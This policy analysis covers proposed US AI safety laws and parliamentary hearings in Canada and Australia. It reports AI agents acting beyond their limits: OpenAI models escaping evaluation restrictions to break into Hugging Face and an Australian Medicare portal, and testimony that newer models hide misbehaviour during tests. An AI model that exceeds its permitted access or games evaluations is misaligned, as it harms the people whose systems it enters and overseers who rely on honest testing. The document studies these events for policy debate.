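The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the draft, according to LawAI, a think tank. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split the draft up and introduced the safety rules separately in July as H.R. 9925. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. After Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan revised the bill without him.

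Two more proposals followed in the first days of December, the SAFE AI Act in the House and the MONITOR Act in the Senate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The table combines that comparison with what Lau and colleagues report about recursive self-improvement in the revised FRONTIER Act.

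| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | Recursive self-improvement | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, if a model is dangerous | Companies must disclose it and undergo audits | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, which must approve advanced models before release | No direct limit reported | Not reported |
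| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | The government can limit its pace and require human oversight | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

#### Private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, describes several tiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough, including for models used only inside the company. This second check matters more for loss of control, because a company could pass the audit by following an inadequate plan.

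Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would count as very large. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would therefore avoid the stricter check. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful.

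The non-profit Fathom (2026) endorsed the bill the day it was introduced. Fathom says that it developed the verification model and has promoted it to policymakers around the country, so it probably influenced the bill and is not a fully independent judge of it. It argues that any test Congress writes into law will soon be out of date, whereas competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one that failed. Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

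The newsletter warns that too few organisations may qualify as verifiers, and that long waits could keep new companies out of the market. In anticipation of a shortage, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to study the supply of verifiers every year. It would also exempt new companies from the strictest check, so a shortage would mostly delay the largest companies.

A bigger weakness is that developers would hire their own verifiers, and a lenient verifier might attract more customers. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, but the threat of losing a licence works best after something has gone wrong, which may be enough for an ordinary accident but is little use against a permanent loss of control. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said private audits alone are inadequate.

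OpenAI's lobbyists have backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to the same newsletter, which cites the *Washington Examiner*. Trahan had faced considerable criticism over the three-year preemption of state laws by the time she published the June draft, according to Roll Call (2026). Her revision addresses much of that criticism, since the federal law would now override only weaker state laws.

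#### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had been making the case for oversight since the summer's incidents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies. In October he called the industry's position a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that puts safety first may fall behind one that doesn't, so voluntary promises tend to break down.

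His bill, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model and resembles the Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024. The most important difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a model would stay off the market if the regulator failed to act, for instance because it was slow or short of staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would go on sale. Licensing is therefore safer if regulators are likely to miss dangers, but it would cause longer delays if they are likely to be slow.

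Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is partly true, since the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the administration's official policy, Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before release, as Hong Kong's *The Standard* notes.

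#### Limits on speed in the SAFE AI Act

Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills. In the announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), Maloy emphasised clear rules for companies and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs talked about models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies.

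The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test each model both before the company used it internally and before release, so the bill would cover part of the period in which the summer's incidents happened. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. Hawley had argued for much the same liability at his September hearing.

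The draft also addresses recursive self-improvement by letting CAISI, the federal testing body, make a company set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The word "meaningful" should rule out the rubber-stamping that the British ban bill might allow.

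CAISI could easily check compliance with a limit on computing power, but a limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder to enforce because there is no agreed unit for measuring them. The draft also lets CAISI choose whether to use its power, so an administration opposed to slowing AI down could legally leave these provisions unused.

Hashim and colleagues, who favor strong regulation, call the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Marius Hobbhahn told the Senate that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers by then, so the rules might take effect just as the danger emerged. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would offer some protection before then. Some delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards before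 companies could meet them.

Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders, but he did not name any. It is unclear which organisations helped write the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has also circulated a bill in Congress. CNA, citing Politico, reported in October that the draft would let the government stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

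The draft therefore names loss of control as a reason to halt a model, but sets a high threshold. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. Because the test is about risk, the government could act before the harm happened, but it would have to convince a judge that disaster was close. A model that hides its behaviour might leave little evidence of that until late.

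Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge's approval because the Pentagon banned the company in February and the administration forced the suspension of its models four months later. The requirement would also benefit the public by stopping an administration from using safety powers to punish a company it disliked. Whether the threshold is right is a separate question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

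Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft applies to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research budget exceeds $1 billion. The draft could therefore cover a developer that sells nothing, which makes it broader in that respect than the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

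Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon went further than the company's draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger depends on how developers train and inspect their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so its probability is not fixed. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

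### A charter for every AI company

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposes licensing the companies as well as their models. She published her National AI Charter Act as a framework on 1 October and has not introduced it as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress itself to approve its charter, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities.

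Testing is only a small part of the plan. Companies would also have to recognise unions, give board seats to workers and public-interest advocates, and choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure they run on. These requirements might appeal to people who distrust the companies for different reasons, but they would also unite much of American business against the proposal. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many firms would need a charter.

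### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. It would also direct the government to seek agreements that prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

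*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes two tests for superintelligence. A system would count if it met either one. The first is whether it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The second test is close to the approach of the British ban bill, which looks at whether a system could defeat the authorities.

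The Standard describes the first test in the House bill differently, as surpassing human abilities across most fields. A current model could meet one version of the test and fail the other. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models already match people at a broad range of tasks, but would find it much harder to show that they surpass people in most fields.

#### The pause and the penalties

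The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system this large, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Unless the bill makes an exception, the ban on modifications could stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

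The pause would have no fixed length. Leaving the new department unstaffed would prolong the pause, so even a president who opposed the department would have a reason to staff it. But a dispute over appointments or funding could also keep the whole industry waiting.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could lose the right to work in AI for ten years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

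#### Whether the bill would ban AI already in use

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw today's AI because of how it treats "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and it counts using a system inside a company as deployment.

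The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models could do both. Schlangen also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mainly because the company used AI in its research. He concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling means "greatly" accelerating research, but he thinks the word "automate" is enough.

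The text mostly supports him. His claim about research is slightly weaker, because a court could decide that automating the process means automating all of it, and people still direct much of the work. But a system needs only one characteristic to be illegal. OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and it is hard to see how a lawyer could argue that they lacked the hacking ability.

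The recklessness requirement would not protect the companies much either. A person is usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it, and a developer that has published a report on its model's hacking skills would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

This part of the bill also conflicts with the pause. Models already on the market could stay there under the pause, but the precursor rule would make it illegal to possess many of them. A supporter might accept that result on the grounds that nobody can properly control today's models, but then the bill is a ban on much of current AI and its title is misleading. The British bill handles this problem better by requiring precautions against dangerous skills without banning every system that has them.

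ITIF (2026) opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on AI advances a "profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices. He exaggerates what a ban on superintelligence alone would do, but his objection to the pause and the precursor rule is fair, because they would stop most improvements to general-purpose models. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

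Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement until people had better control of it. He thinks it might win some Republican votes. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to Schlangen, so a new bill would need to be more precise. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address the subject directly, but they overlook the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban automated AI research under another name. Casar and Amodei still disagree about banning superintelligence, but both now want the law to restrict the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

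#### ControlAI's separate draft

The Sanders–Casar bill is easy to confuse with the draft that ControlAI has shared with congressional offices in both parties. ControlAI's draft would leave other AI development legal, so it suits Republicans better, since they would have little reason to support a general pause or a new federal department.

The word "precursor" appears in both the Sanders–Casar bill and the British bill that ControlAI drafted. The drafters may have read the same material or talked to each other, but the shared word doesn't prove that ControlAI wrote any of the American bill. ControlAI agrees with the American bill's permanent ban. The bill's pause is further from ControlAI's position, since ControlAI's Andrea Miotti has argued that slowing AI down does nothing about the danger.

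### The votes needed

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, including independents who sit with them. They had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. The last column of the table assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
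| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The figures for the House and for overriding a veto assume full attendance, because the number of votes needed depends on how many members vote. Overriding a veto would take the votes of about 18 per cent of House Republicans and 25 per cent of Senate Republicans, so the Senate is the bigger obstacle.

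Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks an AI safety bill could probably get 60 votes. Republicans such as Hawley and John Kennedy have called for action. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. It may be the bipartisan bill that Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce in September. Thune's support would make four Republican votes easy to find, though probably for a bill milder than licensing.

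The assumption that Democrats will vote together is optimistic. Trahan, Schiff and Jacobs already support different kinds of regulation, and a ban would divide the party further. Committees may also compete for control of AI legislation. Lau and colleagues report that, to protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI. The Sanders–Casar bill went to the House oversight committee and the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, so a combined bill would have to satisfy both.

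A presidential veto is the main obstacle to a strict bill. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Trump could argue that these audits make a law unnecessary. Wiblin doubts that, at today's level of concern, Congress could override a veto without weakening the bill so much that it was not especially useful.

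He suggests several ways around a veto. Congress could start with measures that might attract very large majorities, such as protecting models from Chinese theft, and perhaps incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. It could put money for CAISI into a bill that must pass to fund the government or defence. The Senate could also question or reject nominees for AI-related posts, and both chambers could make company staff testify under oath.

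Attaching a measure to the annual defence bill is the most promising of these routes, but it doesn't guarantee success. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and both chambers overrode him within days because large majorities wanted the rest of it. Such support would help a modest AI measure much more than a licence or a ban, because negotiators would probably remove a controversial provision before the bill reached the president.

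Wiblin thinks stricter rules probably won't pass until there is another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach, and he wants people to draft good legislation before then. His prediction is plausible, since the breach prompted several of these bills. He also expects the typical lawmaker in that debate to know much less about AI, and the public to favour a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Congress could then rush through a bill like Sanders–Casar without resolving the conflict between its pause and its precursor rule.

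## Committee evidence in Canada and Australia

Campaigners warned the Canadian Parliament about superintelligence in 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Australia, the subject became front-page news in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. Witnesses in Ottawa asked for an international ban, while politicians in Sydney mostly wanted to know why OpenAI had taken so long to disclose the breach.

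### ControlAI's briefings in Ottawa

ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, who previously worked with Yoshua Bengio at the Quebec research institute Mila, leads the work. ControlAI says he personally briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, but it gives no personal total for other months.

In ControlAI's impact report, Andrea Miotti also writes that the group's work "led to a series of hearings" in Parliament, but the dates don't fit this very well. The House of Commons ethics committee (the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics) adopted the motion for its AI study on 17 September 2025, two days after MPs returned from their summer break. ControlAI's page mentions appearing before a Senate committee, which heard the group in April 2026, so the nine months probably started no earlier than July 2025.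 That would have left little time to persuade anyone before the motion.

Most of the briefings also seem to have come after the hearings began. Miotti reported in March 2026 that the number of lawmakers ControlAI had briefed in Canada and Germany had grown from about 50 to more than 100 in the previous two months. It had therefore briefed at most about 50 Canadian lawmakers by January, when several safety witnesses had already testified. The motion, printed in the record of the 26 November meeting (House of Commons of Canada, 2025), called for a study of AI, the challenges it poses and how to regulate it, but did not mention superintelligence.

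ControlAI may well have influenced who testified. Parties on a Canadian committee usually submit lists of witnesses they want, so a group that has briefed a member can ask that member to propose someone. Three of the witnesses in December and January worked for ControlAI, advised it or had helped found it. But AI Governance and Safety Canada, a domestic non-profit, was also lobbying, and had been making recommendations to the federal government since 2022.

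ControlAI asks Canadian members to support a statement that Canada should negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. This is a much stronger request than its British statement, which asks only for binding regulation. AI Governance Tracker, a website that catalogues policy documents, names nine MPs and seven senators who signed the Canadian statement. They include the former Liberal ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, four Conservatives, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. Even without the rest of the Bloc, sixteen signatures for an explicit ban are a better sign of support for ControlAI's actual policy than a longer list of signatures on the British statement.

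### What witnesses told the ethics committee

Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, testified on 26 November. At the next meeting, the Bloc MP Luc Thériault summarised Bourgon's proposal. Bourgon thought that a global shutdown of advanced AI work was not yet politically feasible, so governments should build what he called an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to order a shutdown later.

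Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, where Miotti had once worked, appeared on 1 December. Leahy also advised ControlAI, which Alfour had helped found. According to the official transcript, the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), Leahy asked the government to:

- recognise superintelligence publicly as a security threat that could cause human extinction;
- begin negotiating an international ban, with limits on precursors such as recursive self-improvement;
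- prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Canada.

Miotti gave the committee almost the same three recommendations eight weeks later.

Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control". This definition partly assumes what he needed to show. A sceptic could accept that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be terrible and still expect developers to build a very capable system that they could control. On that point, Leahy's evidence was that developers train their models instead of writing them line by line, and do not understand the result. He quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that people understood perhaps 3 per cent of how the systems work, a figure Leahy thought was too high.

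On 26 January, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, gave the more concrete example of ChatGPT reinforcing some users' paranoid delusions, which OpenAI had not intended. Adler said the company had publicly called this kind of behaviour a priority but had not tested for it, although he had run suitable tests himself for less than a dollar (the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026)). He called this case "easy mode" because anyone could see the fault. Newer models, he said, were learning to hide misbehaviour during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars had detected emissions tests and temporarily polluted less.

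Adler's testimony is good evidence that a company can release a model without knowing how it will behave, and can neglect easy precautions. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, since OpenAI could still change the model once people complained.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs AI Governance and Safety Canada, asked for less domestic action than Leahy and Miotti did. His group's plan, published the previous October, would make AI a cabinet priority, protect infrastructure and displaced workers, and hold public hearings across the country. Canada would also prepare a treaty for the United States and China to sign once a crisis convinced them they had no alternative. This is a more realistic role for Canada than trying to stop either country by example, though a treaty that depends on a crisis might come too late.

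### How members questioned them

Several members asked what would happen if other countries carried on. The Conservative Gabriel Hardy feared that Canada would fall behind, and his colleague Michael Barrett asked about Russia and China. Alfour replied that nobody could control a superintelligence, so whoever built one would lose along with everybody else. He conceded that there was a real race before that point, because countries could still control their systems and gain from stronger ones.

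Leahy told the committee that developers might not recognise the first superintelligence until long after they had built it. This concession weakens his claim that every country would benefit from stopping on its own. If he is right, no government would know when the race had stopped benefiting it, and each would have a reason to go a little further. This is a strong argument for an international agreement, but it also suggests that Canada's example would persuade few other countries.

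Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons because software crosses borders easily. Leahy largely agreed. He said that export controls on software had rarely worked well and that a superintelligence might be a computer file nobody could delete. Miotti was more optimistic in January. Like Lord Goldsmith in Britain, he pointed to the scarce chips and huge data centres that training requires. Governments could require data centre owners to report forbidden work and shut down those that refused. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the committee on 2 February that verification was "absolutely feasible", according to openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary records.

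Leahy and Miotti were describing different stages. Inspectors can look for a large training run, but they can't recall a finished model once somebody has copied it, so enforcement would have to happen before training ended. Enforcement would also get harder as training needed less computing power. Alfour acknowledged this when he called the list of precursors "a moving target".

Miotti cited human cloning as a precedent for leading by example. He said that Japan and Britain banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep and that scores of countries followed. But human cloning never had an industry behind it, while AI companies, he told the same hearing, were investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

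Barrett also thought Parliament might have to deal with chatbots and sexual deepfakes first. Another Conservative, Michael Cooper, spent his time on teenagers and chatbots. Adler answered that these harms came from the same competition that made companies careless about superintelligence. Miotti said existing law should deal with them and that the committee need not choose between them and superintelligence. The same panel included Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line project after a relative was hospitalised, convinced that ChatGPT was conscious. His project had collected about 300 cases of psychosis, including 82 hospitalisations, but he offered no proof that chatbots had caused them.

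Adler and Miotti had described superintelligence as something companies were still trying to build. Sari, however, told the witnesses that it already existed and was "taking over as we speak", and the witness who answered him also described it as something that could already train itself. Thériault then tried to clear up a related confusion by asking Miotti to distinguish specialised AI, such as cancer detection, from the general-purpose systems he wanted to restrict.

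One member told the Future of Life Institute's witnesses that a scientific consensus was becoming clearer with every sitting. But that day's first panel was Aguirre, his colleague Max Tegmark and David Krueger, a Montreal computer scientist who also supports ControlAI's statement. Everyone on the first panel on 1 December had come from Conjecture. Hardy had noticed more variety, since earlier witnesses had described AI's great benefits to the committee. A panel that paired Leahy with a scientist who doubted him would have helped members more than hearing the two sides on different days.

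### The other committees and the government's reply

ControlAI also lists appearances before the Commons industry committee and two Senate committees. Leahy testified to the Senate's transport and communications committee on 15 April, alongside law professor Emily Laidlaw, who argued that Canada needed to update its laws for AI (Senate of Canada). The Senate's human rights committee had opened its study in February, focused on vulnerable groups and the right to work, so ControlAI was presenting its message to inquiries that senators had designed for other purposes.

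This work has not clearly produced a recommendation for a ban. In April the ethics committee's chair, John Brassard, complained that competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" were holding up the AI study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). It is unclear whether that committee or the industry committee has since reported. The Senate's social affairs committee has a separate AI study due by the end of December.

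The government's position has changed, but it does not include a ban. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, took the job in 2025 promising to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". In December Thériault complained that Solomon did not want to meet the ethics committee, but Solomon appeared before it on 5 February. By September 2026 he was calling the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Asked whether AI was an existential risk, he said only that the government took all the risks seriously. He pointed to $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's project to build safer AI.

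On 22 September Prime Minister Mark Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capabilities. The proposal is quite close to what witnesses had requested on verification, but it omits the prohibition they also sought. However, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the leaders' stated reason was that AI systems had recently evaded test safeguards and entered real systems. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports Solomon as saying that worries about models slipping out of control were real but not new. The summer's breaches explain the timing better than hearings held seven or more months earlier, although the hearings may have made ministers readier to respond.

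In November Canada also signed a French-led declaration on early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would fail without regulators to enforce it. Around the same time, the government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had said in September that estimates of extinction risk were a "gut vibe check" and misled the public. He is right that these estimates are not measurements, but this does not show that the risk is small.

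### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model looking for answers during an evaluation got into a portal holding non-public statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

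The email came twelve weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI said the model had not reached personal health records. Its agents had also accessed data on other Australian government sites, at least five in all, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any time, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But for at least six weeks the company did not know what its model had done, which would have made it hard to supervise the agent properly.

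OpenAI apologised in late September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the federal Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026)). Sam Altman declined to appear.

### Kwon's evidence in Sydney

Kwon opened the hearing on 6 October by apologising again. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They had also wanted to establish more facts first. He accepted that both decisions were mistakes.

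He admitted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. He also called the intrusion "not super sophisticated", which made it more worrying for the government.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would tell victims immediately, even with incomplete information, and would set up an Australian taskforce on the risks of more capable AI. Kwon said that the week before, the company had warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. It now monitored training in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, at a cost of over US$500,000 a day.

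He suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, because someone might deliberately use agents against them. The advice was sensible, but following it would make the public pay for some of the protection against OpenAI's mistakes.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case. Executives from Microsoft and Google also appeared. The committee's 12 members came from Labor, the Liberals and the independents. Their remit extended beyond the breach, and musicians and publishers used the hearings to oppose weaker copyright rules for AI training.

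Australia has specialist safety groups, including Good Ancestors, a charity that had campaigned for a national AI safety institute before the breach. But no such group appears among the witnesses named in press accounts of the hearing, and there is little public evidence of a briefing campaign in Canberra on the scale ControlAI claims for its campaign in Ottawa. A group may still have sent a submission or met members privately.

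The hearings were due to continue until 9 October. The government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. It was also examining whether the breach had broken Australian law. Emails and texts later showed delays within the government as well, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee has issued its report or the government has decided on a reporting law.

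### A campaign compared with an incident

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What set the agenda | A general study of AI, with many witnesses from safety groups | OpenAI's breach, within a wider inquiry |
| Main frame | Extinction, in competition with harm from chatbots and deepfakes | A recent incident and the company's failure to report it |
| Main remedy discussed | An international ban on superintelligence | Compulsory incident reporting |
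| Government's response | Research money and non-binding international statements | A taskforce, reviews and a possible reporting law |

Because of the breach, a senior company executive had to explain a specific failure to Australian politicians. The Canadian committee had no such witness. Leahy and Miotti could tell members what they thought AI companies were doing, and Adler could describe what he had seen before he left OpenAI, but none of them could commit a company to anything.

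But the breach also narrowed the discussion. Reported questions to Kwon were largely about the late email, and much less about whether OpenAI should have been running such an agent with a route to the internet. A law requiring a report within days of discovery would have removed only part of the delay. Services Australia would have known in August, but the model would still have entered the portal in June and OpenAI would still have missed it. An effective law would also have to make developers monitor their agents and keep records that an outsider could inspect.

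Public worry does not explain the difference between the two countries' remedies very well, because Australians were already worried. In a JWS Research survey in August, before Albanese disclosed the breach, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. After the disclosure, politicians had a specific complaint, and reporting was the obvious remedy. It would also require little extra from OpenAI, which had already promised to report incidents voluntarily and would now get what Kwon called "clear expectations".

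The Canadian and Australian parliaments, like Britain's, have little direct power over the companies most likely to build superintelligence. A Canadian ban would leave those companies free to continue elsewhere. With a reporting law, the Australian government could at least learn of attacks on its own systems, if foreign companies obeyed the law. Miotti's proposal to the Canadian committee would be more useful for preventing such attacks. He said that developers of the most powerful systems should have to show that their plans were sensible before going ahead, as bridge builders do. An inspector reviewing OpenAI's test in advance could have asked how the company would know if the agent reached a real website.

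## Open letters, constituent emails and election money

An adviser from a small campaign group has little standing with most legislators. She is seldom a famous scientist, she usually lives outside the constituency, and she can't offer votes. Campaigns outside the legislature help make up for this. Open letters supply well-known names, and mailing lists and protests supply voters who care about the subject. In the United States, political committees also spend large sums to help candidates they favor and defeat others.

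### Three open letters

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred people signed it, including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it.

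The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu signed the sentence. ControlAI refers to it in the statement it shows British parliamentarians, and a member who is nervous about the word "extinction" can reply that Sam Altman signed it too. But the signatories agreed only that the risk deserved attention. Many of them would reject a ban, so citing the sentence in support of one goes beyond what they agreed to.

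The Future of Life Institute's letter of October 2025 was much more specific, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

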